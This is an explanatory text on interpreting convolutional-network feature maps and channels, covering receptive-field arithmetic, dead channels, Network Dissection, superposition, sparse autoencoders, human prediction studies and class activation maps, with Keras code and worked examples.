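In the textbook's network, it is unreliable to match a bright square in a late panel to whatever is at the same place in the photograph, as readers often do. Each cell in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field of 78×78 pixels, but the fields of neighbouring cells are only 16 pixels apart, because the four pooling layers each double the step. Two cells side by side therefore share 62 of their 78 columns of pixels. A pixel in the middle of the picture can affect 25 of the 49 cells, while the pixel in the top-left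 corner can affect only one.

It is hard to tell from a panel whether a cat's ear caused an activation. A 78×78-pixel window that contains an ear may also contain an eye, part of the other ear and some of the background, and any of these could have caused it.

Stretching the 7×7 map over the photograph adds another error. The software draws each cell as a square about 26 pixels wide, but the receptive fields are bunched towards the middle of the picture because the network uses no padding. The table counts cells and pixels from zero and applies to both rows and columns.

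| Cell | Pixels it covers in the stretched map | Pixels that can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0–25 | 0–77 |
| 3 (middle) | 77–102 | 48–125 |
| 6 (last) | 154–179 | 96–173 |

The middle cell is nearly in the right place, but the first is about 26 pixels too far towards the edge, and the last about 32. Drawing a 78×78 outline around the true receptive field avoids these errors. The last column of the table also shows that the bottom six rows and the rightmost six columns of the picture can't affect the last layer, because pooling drops leftover rows and columns when a map has an odd size.

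Pixels near the centre of a receptive field generally reach the output by more routes than pixels near the edge. With two consecutive 3×3 layers, the centre pixel has nine routes and a corner pixel has one. The cause of a bright cell is therefore more likely to be near the centre, although trained weights can favour any part of the field. Finding the cause in a particular picture requires changing parts of the picture and checking whether the cell's brightness changes.

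### Watching the grid live

With the live viewer by Yosinski and colleagues, a user can hold an object up to a webcam, move it, cover it or turn it, and watch which panels change. The viewer uses a network nearly identical to AlexNet.

In the best-known result, channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer, conv5, responded to human faces, a cat's face and the faces of lions in a photograph. Its bright area moved with faces across the picture, and the response persisted through changes in size, pose, lighting and surroundings. ImageNet has no "face" class, although many of its photographs contain faces. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that the network learned to detect faces because they provide partial information that helps tell other classes apart. They also found channels for text, flowers and fruit in the fourth and fifth layers, and were surprised that single channels matched such recognisable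 things.

This is much stronger evidence than a still grid, because if the bright area follows the face while the background stays put, the background isn't the cause. It would be hard to rule out the background from one photograph, since a conv5 cell in AlexNet has a receptive field of 163×163 pixels, by the same arithmetic as before, in a picture 227 pixels wide.

This evidence is limited because a user can only try the objects at hand. Channel 151 is also one striking example out of 256, so it doesn't contradict Fleuret's view that most channels have no clear meaning. Fleuret's slides show randomly picked channels, which give a better idea of a typical one.

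The viewer also showed that some changes in a grid don't reflect a meaningful change in the scene. While conv5 was fairly stable, the last three layers changed noticeably with tiny changes in the input, and the class probabilities often varied with webcam noise alone. Yosinski and colleagues had expected steady, low probabilities for scenes that contain none of the 1,000 classes. When comparing two frames, it helps to first compare two frames of the same still scene to see how much the activations vary anyway.

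### Silent channels and dead channels

A blank panel can mean that the pattern is absent from the picture, as the textbook says, or that the channel is dead, meaning it outputs zero everywhere for practically every input. One picture isn't enough to tell which.

A channel can die when a gradient descent step makes the input to its ReLU negative for every possible image. Suppose a channel has a single weight w = 0.2 and a bias b = 0.1, and its inputs lie between 0 and 1, so its output is between 0.1 and 0.3. On one batch, the loss has a slope of 4 with respect to both w and b. With a learning rate of 0.01, w falls to 0.16 and b to 0.06, and the channel still works. With a learning rate of 0.1, w falls to −0.2 and b to −0.3. The input to the ReLU is then always between −0.5 and −0.3, so the channel always outputs zero. Small changes to w and b no longer affect the output, so the slope of the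 loss with respect to each is zero and gradient descent stops updating them.

Many dead channels can be a symptom of a learning rate that is too high. A dead channel can sometimes recover, because earlier layers continue to change and may bring its inputs back into a range where it responds. An optimiser such as Adam, which also uses gradients from earlier steps, can keep moving the channel's weights for a while. Wrong preprocessing can also blank channels, so it should be ruled out before retraining the network.

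The test for a dead channel is to run many pictures through the network and record each channel's highest activation. This code does so with the validation set and the `probe` model from the previous section:

```python
peaks = None
for pictures, labels in validation_dataset:
    *maps, p_dog = probe.predict(pictures, verbose=0)
    new = [m.max(axis=(0, 1, 2)) for m in maps]
    peaks = new if peaks is None else [
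        np.maximum(a, b) for a, b in zip(peaks, new)]
always_zero = [int((p == 0).sum()) for p in peaks]
```

`always_zero` gives the number of channels in each layer that never responded to the pictures tested. This can include working channels that respond only rarely, so the more rarely a working channel might respond, the more pictures you need. The table gives the probability that a working channel responds to none of the pictures in a random sample.

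| Share of pictures that activate the channel | 1 picture | 100 pictures | 300 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.003% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 1% | 99% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

A layer with many channels needs a larger sample. If each of the 512 channels in the last layer responded to 1% of pictures, a test with 300 pictures would wrongly count about 25 of them as dead. A test with 1,000 would probably count none. As a rule of thumb, if a channel is zero on n random pictures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all such pictures activate it. For the 1,000 validation pictures, that limit is 0.3%.

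The sample also has to be varied, because a channel that responds to dogs' muzzles may stay inactive on a thousand pictures of cats. Training pictures are better for testing whether a channel is stuck, because only they produce gradients. This test should include the random flips, rotations and zooms used in training, since one of them may activate a channel that the original pictures don't.

A few dead channels do little harm. In the last layer, the average of a dead channel is zero, so it adds nothing to the logit and only wastes some weights. If a large share of a layer is dead, it makes sense to retrain with a lower learning rate and compare the number of dead channels.

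### How Zeiler and Fergus found faults in an architecture

Zeiler and Fergus provided the classic case of improving a network by looking at its features more than a decade ago. They started from their own copy of AlexNet, which had a top-5 error of 18.1% on ImageNet's validation images. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class isn't among the five to which the network assigns the highest probabilities.

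"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" takes each channel's nine strongest activations over the validation images and projects each one back to pixels, instead of showing raw feature maps. To project an activation, the procedure sets all other activations in the layer to zero and runs backwards through the network. At a pooling layer, it returns each value to the position of the original maximum, which it recorded on the forward pass. It then applies a ReLU and the same filters, flipped, and repeats these steps until it reaches the pixels. The projection shows roughly which pattern the channel responded to, whereas a feature map shows where it responded.

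The pictures showed that the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that some filters were "dead". The second layer showed aliasing, a false pattern that appears when samples are too far apart. This was caused by the stride of AlexNet's first layer, which is the distance a filter moves between positions. The stride was 4, so the layer computed an output only at every fourth pixel in each direction.

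If stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a filter that moves 4 pixels at a time meets each stripe at a slightly different point and returns to the same point only after 20 pixels. The fine stripes therefore look like broad ones in the feature map, repeating every 20 pixels. A stride of 2 keeps the true spacing because it takes 2.5 samples per stripe, just above the minimum of two.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the stride from 4 to 2 and the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7. The new pictures had no visible aliasing and fewer dead features, and the top-5 error fell to 16.5%. The top-1 error, which counts only the most probable class, fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

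The comparison wasn't a clean test of the diagnosis, because the new network also had a different stride in its second layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5. AlexNet's connections in those layers were sparse only because the network was split across two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus report no run with the first-layer changes alone, so their results don't show how much of the 1.6 points came from removing the aliasing. A smaller stride also produces larger maps and requires more computation, which might help for other reasons. The pictures did suggest a specific change worth trying.

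They also noticed during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest, so they capped the root mean square of each filter's weights at 0.1. In an ordinary grid, this fault would show up on a per-layer scale as a few bright panels among dark ones, but a per-channel scale would hide it. Aliasing is harder to spot in raw maps, but broad stripes or checkerboards where the photograph has only fine texture, such as fur or fabric, may indicate it.

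### A network whose edge filters appear late

Edge detectors don't always appear in the first layer, though that is the most familiar part of the depth pattern. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained an ImageNet network that shrank its maps with strides instead of pooling layers. They expected to find Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes in one direction, in the first layer, as is common in image networks. In their pictures of the first three layers, Gabor filters appeared only in the third.

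These pictures, like those of Zeiler and Fergus, are projections to pixels rather than raw maps. The network's first layer had the same 11×11 filters and stride of 4 that Zeiler and Fergus had criticised. Its second layer had 1×1 filters, which mix the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. The third layer is therefore the first to combine neighbouring positions from earlier maps, and its receptive field is 19×19 pixels. This may help explain the late edge filters, but Springenberg and colleagues don't give a reason.

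The network still came close to AlexNet's accuracy with about a sixth as many weights. Its top-1 error was 41.2%, compared with the 40.7% reported for AlexNet. Someone whose first-layer panels show no clean edges should therefore check the accuracy before concluding that training failed.

### Artefacts in vision transformers

Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, also produce artefacts in their maps. They divide a picture into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, so the sizes (norms) of the tokens can form a grid like a feature map. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found isolated tokens with very high norms, mostly in plain background areas, which the network used for internal computations. Training the network with extra tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, removed the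 artefacts. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in one model to fewer than ten neurons in one layer, and moved them to an added token without retraining. When they set those neurons to zero instead, the model's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%, so the model depended on the artefacts. In a second model, a linear classifier reached 84.5% on ImageNet from an outlier token alone, compared with 73.3% from a token at the centre of the picture. A bright spot on plain sky can therefore hold information about the whole picture and very little about the sky. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the question across architectures and treats the top 2% of each model's tokens by norm as outliers. Every model has outliers under that definition, so finding out whether they behave differently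 requires comparing them with the remaining tokens.

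## What a single channel responds to

When a panel in the grid seems to pick out one kind of thing, readers may name the channel after it. In *Kinematic analysis of structural mechanics based on convolutional neural network*, Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2024) trained a small network to tell stable bar structures, such as a triangle with hinged corners, from unstable ones, such as a four-sided frame with hinged corners. They ran one test image through the network, placed the first layer's four feature maps side by side, and concluded from this figure that the second channel should be a hinge detector and the fourth a bar detector.

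Both names fit the picture, but so do simpler descriptions. The first layer's filters cover only 3×3 pixels, so its channels can't respond to the overall shape of anything larger. In the paper's explanatory drawings, the hinges are red circles and the bars are black lines. If the training images have the same colours, a channel that responds to anything red would be active at every hinge, and one that responds to anything dark would be active along every bar. Zhang and colleagues also generated the input that activates the second channel most strongly. It contained patches of red, which fits the name "red detector" at least as well as "hinge detector".

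The network's accuracy on such images can't settle this, because a red detector would find the hinges just as well. Three extra drawings could:

| Drawing | Hinge detector | Red detector | Joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blue hinge | Active | Inactive | Active |
| A red square on an empty background | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Two black bars joined without a hinge | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

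In the first layer, you can also check what a channel responds to from its weights. On a patch of uniform colour, a filter's output is the red value times the sum of its nine red weights, plus the same for green and blue, plus the bias. If the three sums are 2, −1 and −1 and the bias is zero, pure red gives 2, pure blue gives −1 and white gives 0, so the channel responds to red areas whether or not they contain a hinge. This check doesn't work in later layers, so identifying what their channels respond to takes many images.

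### Testing a label on many pictures

A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large set of pictures through the network and record one number per picture for the channel, such as the highest activation in its feature map.
2. Look at the exemplar images, which are the pictures with the highest numbers, together with some from the middle of the range and some random ones.
3. Write down a label that is specific enough to be wrong.
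4. Collect new pictures with and without the thing in the label, and count how often the channel responds to each.

This code does the first two steps for one channel in the last layer of the cats-versus-dogs network, using the `probe` model from earlier:

```python
k = 5                                        # the channel to study
pictures, scores = [], []
for batch, labels in validation_dataset:
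    *maps, p_dog = probe.predict(batch, verbose=0)
    scores.append(maps[-1][..., k].max(axis=(1, 2)))
    pictures.append(batch.numpy().astype("uint8"))
pictures, scores = np.concatenate(pictures), np.concatenate(scores)

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
exemplars = np.argsort(scores)[::-1][:9]
limits = np.linspace(0, scores.max(), 11)
levels = []
for low, high in zip(limits[:-1], limits[1:]):
    found = np.flatnonzero((scores > low) & (scores <= high))
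    levels.append(rng.choice(found, min(3, len(found)), replace=False))
randoms = rng.choice(len(scores), 9, replace=False)
```

The code keeps the pictures as well as the scores because Keras, by default, reshuffles this kind of dataset on each pass. `levels` holds up to three pictures from each of ten equal intervals between zero and the highest score. Gorton (2024) chose examples this way in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, since the top examples alone can give a false impression. It also helps to outline the receptive field of the strongest position in each picture.

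Exemplars can agree by chance. Half of the validation pictures show dogs, so if a channel is unrelated to the class, the probability that its nine exemplars all show dogs is about (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. The last layer has 512 channels, so even if none of them were related to the class, about one would have nine dogs and about one would have nine cats.

The exemplars also leave out the misses. Suppose the label is "dog's muzzle", and the channel counts as active above a level chosen in advance. The results on 200 new pictures might be:

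| | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle visible | 45 | 55 |
| No muzzle | 5 | 95 |

Of the 50 pictures that activate the channel, 45 show a muzzle, so the exemplars would probably make "muzzle" seem like the right label. But the channel misses more than half of the muzzles. It may respond only to dark ones, or only to those seen from the front. A narrower label needs to be tested on new pictures, because the old ones suggested it.

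The 90% also depends on how common muzzles are. If only 100 pictures in 1,000 showed one, the same channel would respond to 45 of those and to about 45 of the other 900, so only about half the pictures that activated it would show a muzzle. The pictures without a dog's muzzle should include some that resemble those with one, such as cats' faces, teddy bears and dogs seen from behind, because a channel that doesn't respond to furniture may still respond to these.

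### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this kind of test into a calculation that needs no human judgement for each channel. They combined several image collections in which people had already outlined objects, parts and materials, and added labels for textures, scenes and colours. The method compares every channel with 1,197 of these concepts:

1. Record the channel's activations at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
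2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image, and mark the pixels above the threshold. The enlargement places each activation at the centre of its receptive field, which avoids the misplacement described in the previous section.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both. Add up both numbers over all the images before dividing.
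4. Accept the channel as a detector for the concept if the result, called intersection over union (IoU), is above 0.04.

Here is the calculation for the concept "cat" with three tiny pictures:

| Picture | Marked pixels | Pixels labelled "cat" | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 8 | 24 |
| B | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 36 | 8 | 44 |

The IoU is 8/44, or 0.18, so the channel counts as a cat detector. Picture A alone would give 0.33. The missed cat in picture B and the false alarm in picture C both lower the score, although neither picture would appear among the exemplars.

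The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since marked and labelled regions of the same total size need to share only about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. However, a channel marks only about 0.5% of all pixels, so its IoU with a colour that fills more than an eighth of all pixels stays below 0.04, even if every marked pixel has that colour.

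Human raters accepted the automatic labels less often than descriptions written by people. They looked at 15 highlighted patches for each channel of AlexNet and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the fifth convolutional layer, raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 channels. For those channels, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human descriptions in a second round. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method can only choose from its list of concepts, which has few words for simple patterns. For one channel that a person had described as "horizontal lines", it chose "crosswalk".

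The results support the usual account of depth, at least for AlexNet. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth.

Comparisons between networks are harder to interpret, because a wider layer has more chances to match a concept. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that at least one channel in each network's last convolutional layer detects, and ranked ResNet first, then VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's fifth layer and simplified the layers after it, many more detectors appeared, although accuracy was half a percentage point lower.

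### Channels with several meanings

Some channels have no single correct label. In the live viewer, Yosinski and colleagues found that channel 2 of conv5 responds most strongly to dogs' faces, but also to the flowers on a blanket. None of its nine exemplars contains flowers, so anyone who looked only at those would have called it a dog-face detector. Network Dissection's counts could miss a second concept in the same way, because the method keeps only the highest-scoring concept for each channel.

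A channel that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Two things with different names can look alike, so a channel that responds to both is not necessarily polysemantic. Bau and colleagues show one GoogLeNet channel that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. The first may respond to a body shape that both animals share, and a jet's fuselage resembles a white ellipsoid. A picture with only the shared property can test this. If the second channel responds to a plain white oval, one description covers both ellipsoids and jets.

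It is harder to say what some channels in GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, respond to. Gorton describes two examples from a 2020 survey of the network's early layers by Olah and colleagues. One channel responds to curves in two very different orientations, and Olah's team couldn't assign the other to any category.

The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has channels by using a combination of channels for each feature, so each channel helps represent several features.

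Suppose a layer has four channels, and each feature activates a different pair of them with strength 1. Four channels form six pairs, so the layer can represent six features. Channel 1 belongs to three of the pairs and therefore responds to three unrelated things. If "dog" is the pair of channels 1 and 2, the next layer can still detect a dog by computing:

dog = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The formula gives 1 for a dog and 0 for any other single feature. It fails when two features occur together. If one activates channels 1 and 3 and another activates channels 2 and 4, all four channels are active and the formula gives 1 even though there is no dog. The scheme is therefore useful mainly when most features are rare and so two seldom occur at the same position.

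If features are combinations of channels, single channels may not deserve special attention. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, found no difference in interpretability between single units in high layers and random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this claim by applying a random rotation to AlexNet's fifth layer.

A rotation replaces the channels with mixtures of them. With two channels, a for muzzles and b for grass, the new ones could be 0.71a + 0.71b and 0.71a − 0.71b. The first new channel responds to both muzzles and grass. No information is lost, because the next layer can recover a by adding the two and multiplying by 0.71, so the rotated network can classify every image exactly as before. But when Bau and colleagues rotated all 256 channels, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The original channels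 therefore matched more concepts than the random mixtures did, though some mixtures still matched one.

This suggests a control for exemplars. Replacing `maps[-1][..., k]` in the code above with `maps[-1] @ direction`, where `direction` is a fixed array of 512 random numbers, gives the exemplars of a random mixture of channels. If they look about as coherent as the channel's own exemplars, that coherence is weak evidence for the channel's label.

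### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to find the combinations. At one position in a convolutional layer, the activations of all the channels form a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder describes that list as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ · dᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is a fixed combination of channels, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature at this position. The term b is the same for every input. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. Other versions keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

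The four-channel example shows why the penalty favours combinations. A dog gives the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). The autoencoder could describe them with two single-channel features, each of strength 1, for a total of 2. With a feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), it needs only that feature, at strength 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training tends to find the dog feature. Training would also merge two different things that nearly always occur together, for the same reason, so a low penalty doesn't guarantee that a feature means anything to a person.

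Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with between two and eight times as many features as channels. The network has a well-known family of channels that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations have no channel. Some of the learned features match these curve channels, and others respond to several of the missing orientations. Gorton checked the features with synthetic curves of many orientations and radii. This is stronger evidence than exemplars because the experimenter controls the stimulus.

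The autoencoder also split up some polysemantic channels. The channel that the survey left uncategorised separated into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and more complex striped patterns. The channel that responds to two curve orientations separated mainly into three features, two that each respond to one orientation and a third that still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger, as one would expect if the double-curve feature was an error.

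*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes itself as a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic comparison. One of its assumptions also turned out to be doubtful. Parts of InceptionV1 run filters of several sizes in parallel branches, and Gorton trained on one branch at a time. A later experiment on all the branches of one layer found no feature that belonged entirely to the 5×5 branch, and many seemed to be spread over several. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) followed up on this and still lists automatic interpretation of the features as future work.

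Most recent work is on other kinds of vision models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in the vision transformer DINOv2, the image generator Stable Diffusion and LLaVA, which combines images with text. The features also helped steer the image generator and classify images unlike the training data. This is some evidence that the features capture something real, but it doesn't show that people have named them correctly.

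Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, are more critical. They trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three vision transformers and three datasets, which gives 27 combinations. All of them reproduced the activations well, accounting for between 89% and 99% of the variance. To test whether the features made sense, they used a language model in place of a person:

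1. One model writes a caption for each of the 16 squares of a picture.
2. A language model reads the captions for five pictures that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation in each square, and proposes a description.
3. The language model then predicts the activations in ten other pictures, using only the description and the captions. Five of these strongly activate the feature and five are random.
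4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations. It didn't correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of autoencoder quality, and most of those measures didn't correlate with each other as expected. Good reconstruction or high sparsity is therefore weak evidence that people will understand the features.

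A low score can also result from captions that leave out the relevant detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so they do carry relevant information. However, the comparison with human judgement is limited. It involved 16 people and two features, "branches" and "water", and the correlation of 0.62 between human and automatic scores has a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

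A sparse autoencoder is rarely the first thing to try on a small convolutional network. Training one takes a lot of activations (Gorton used 5 billion), and each feature it finds needs the same tests as a channel. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work that recommends controlled interventions on features in addition to looking at their top examples.

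### Synthetic pictures

Feature visualisation generates pictures that activate a channel, instead of searching a dataset for them. It starts from random pixels and changes them to raise the channel's activation, much as gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss. After many steps, the picture activates the channel very strongly. Zhang and colleagues got their patches of red this way.

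In the first layer, the patch that maximizes a filter's output gives no information beyond the filter's weights. The output is a weighted sum, so the best patch has the highest possible value wherever the weight is positive and the lowest wherever it is negative. For the filter with columns −1, 0 and 1, the best patch has a black left column and a white right column, and the middle column can have any values.

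In later layers, the unmodified procedure tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine, noisy, unrecognisable patterns. Yosinski and colleagues therefore alternated the steps with corrections such as blurring the picture slightly and shrinking its pixel values towards the average. The final picture depends on these corrections as well as on the channel. For channel 2 of conv5, the synthetic pictures partly showed the flowers that were missing from the nine exemplars, so the two methods can complement each other. Synthetic pictures can also be made misleading, so they need the same checks as any other evidence for a label.

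### Whether people can predict activations

People who understand a channel should be able to predict which new pictures will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine at the opposite extreme. The participant then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activates the channel. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

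The ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic pictures, and close to chance with no references. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic pictures. When people saw only one strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic picture, which is a good reason to look at more than one exemplar. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than those without.

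Borowski and colleagues point out that these numbers are close to a best case, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. Ranking two ordinary pictures is much harder than telling a picture that activates a dog channel extremely strongly from one that hardly activates it.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the experiment online with 767 units from nine models. They collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Larger models and larger training sets brought no improvement over GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the comparison. Network Dissection, by contrast, ranked ResNet well ahead of GoogLeNet, but it counts the concepts in a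 layer rather than measuring how well people understand a typical unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder for two of the models by replacing the most extreme photographs in the choice with less extreme ones. The strongly activating photograph now came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than about 99% of the dataset did. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell nearly to chance with synthetic pictures. At the 95th and 85th percentiles, accuracy dropped further. Even when people understood a unit well in the easy version, they did not reliably understand it in the harder versions. People therefore learn from exemplars what the strongest activations look like, but learn much less about the ordinary activations that fill most of a feature-map grid.

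The design also has a flaw, because people can choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to, by ruling out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it responds to. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

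Measured against these baselines, the two models in the 2023 results switch order. ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but ResNet-50 is about 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26. The 92% in the original experiment may partly reflect the same elimination, since those participants also saw weakly activating references.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that can't be solved by elimination. In one, people click where they expect a feature to be active in a new picture. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The median score for clicking, on a scale where 50 is chance, was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet images and between 71 and 80 for four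 models of similar size with broader training, including DINOv2.

Across the six models, features active in small regions were easier to understand. This makes sense, because a small region gives people a definite thing to look at. But the relation may not hold for individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for it among their units and found nothing reliable, and six models are a small sample.

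People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. Of the six models, they were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68 out of 5. But those features also had the lowest score for clicking, and people's descriptions of the same feature agreed less than for any other model.

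## Whether the prediction depends on a channel

A channel can have a well-tested label and still make no difference to the prediction. Three claims about a channel are easy to confuse: that it is active, that it carries information about the class, and that the output depends on it. A feature-map grid shows only whether the channel is active. Finding out whether it carries information about the class takes many labelled pictures. For example, a channel carries such information if its average activation is usually about 4.0 on dogs and 1.0 on cats. The output may still not depend on that channel, because the network can use the same information from other channels. Showing that the output does depend on it requires examining the weights or running an experiment.

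### The last layer, where the sum is exact

In the cats-versus-dogs network, the effect of each channel in the last convolutional layer is easy to calculate. The logit is the bias b plus the average aₖ of each of the 512 feature maps multiplied by its weight wₖ:

logit = b + Σₖ wₖ · aₖ

The product wₖ · aₖ is the channel's contribution to the logit. A channel with a mean of 4.0 and a weight of 0.01 adds 0.04. A channel with a mean of 0.2 and a weight of 1.5 adds 0.30, over seven times as much, although its panel would probably look much darker on a per-layer scale.

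With `maps` holding the feature maps of the cat picture, the code is:

```python
w, b = model.layers[-1].get_weights()
w = w[:, 0]                                  # one weight per channel
last = maps[-1][0]                           # 7×7 positions, 512 channels
contribution = last.mean(axis=(0, 1)) * w
logit = contribution.sum() + b[0]
order = np.argsort(-np.abs(contribution))    # largest effects first
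```

As a check, `1 / (1 + np.exp(-logit))` should equal `p_dog`. Positive contributions favour "dog" and negative ones favour "cat". The last grid is much more useful with the panels tiled in this order and the contribution printed above each.

A channel's contribution can be large without distinguishing one picture from another. If a channel averages about 4.0 on every picture and has a weight of 0.5, it adds about 2.0 to each picture's logit, much like a bias. Subtracting the channel's average over the validation set before multiplying by the weight shows what sets one picture apart. If the channel averages 4.2 on that picture, the result is 0.1 instead of 2.1.

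It is better to compare channels by their effect on the logit than on the probability. Removing a contribution of 0.30 lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.574 to 0.5 if the logit was 0.3, but only from 0.982 to 0.976 if it was 4.

### Class activation maps

Each average is a sum over 49 positions divided by 49, so the calculation can also start by adding up the channels at each position. With fₖ(x, y) for the activation of channel k at position (x, y):

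M(x, y) = (1/49) · Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(x, y)

logit = b + Σ M(x, y), summed over all positions

M is a class activation map, a technique from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015). The paper's version uses sums instead of averages and sets the bias to zero. In the code above, the map is `last @ w / 49`.

Here is an example with two channels and 2×2 maps, which means dividing by 4 instead of 49:

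```
channel A       channel B        class activation map
weight 0.5      weight -0.3

4  0            0  0              0.5    0
0  0            2  2             -0.15  -0.15
```

Both channels have an average of 1.0, so they contribute 0.5 and −0.3, for a total of 0.2. The four values of the map also add up to 0.2. The map shows where the evidence is but not which channels supply it. If two channels cancel at one position, the map is zero there, as it would be if neither were active.

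Zhou and colleagues tested how well class activation maps locate objects by drawing a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's maximum. On the ImageNet localisation test, their best version, trained only on class labels, had a top-5 error of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on boxes. They had removed GoogLeNet's last layers to get 14×14 maps because they believed the original 7×7 maps were too coarse for accurate boxes. The maps in the cats-versus-dogs network are also 7×7, so its class activation maps locate things only roughly.

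Deep Learning with Python uses a generalisation called Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by the average slope of the class score with respect to that channel's activations. In the cats-versus-dogs network, the slope of the logit for channel k is wₖ/49 at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant factor.

The book applies Grad-CAM to Xception, a larger network, with a photograph of two African elephants as input. The calf's ears are bright in the heatmap, and the book says the network probably uses them to tell African from Indian elephants. That is plausible, but the heatmap alone doesn't show it, because the ears might raise the scores for both species equally. A heatmap of the difference between the two species' logits would be a better test.

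The book's code uses the slope of the softmax probability, which compares "African elephant" with every other class and weights each comparison by that class's probability. Of the 0.097 probability left for the other classes, "tusker" has 0.055 and "Indian elephant" has 0.016, so the comparison with "tusker" gets 57% of the weight and the comparison with "Indian elephant" gets 17%. The code also sets negative values to zero, which hides any evidence against the class.

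### Why earlier layers have no exact split

In earlier layers, the effect of one channel depends on the others because of the ReLUs and max pooling that follow. For example, the formula from the previous section, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0, so each input seems to account for the whole output, and the two effects add up to 2. No way of dividing the output of 1 between the two inputs is uniquely correct.

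Integrated gradients is one convention for dividing the change in the output among the activations. The method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values, averages the output's slope with respect to each one, and multiplies that average by the activation. In the example, both slopes are 0 for the first half of the increase and 1 for the second, so each input gets 0.5. The contributions add up to the total change in the output, apart from small errors from using a limited number of steps. A different starting point can give a different division.

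*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ResNet-50, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were.

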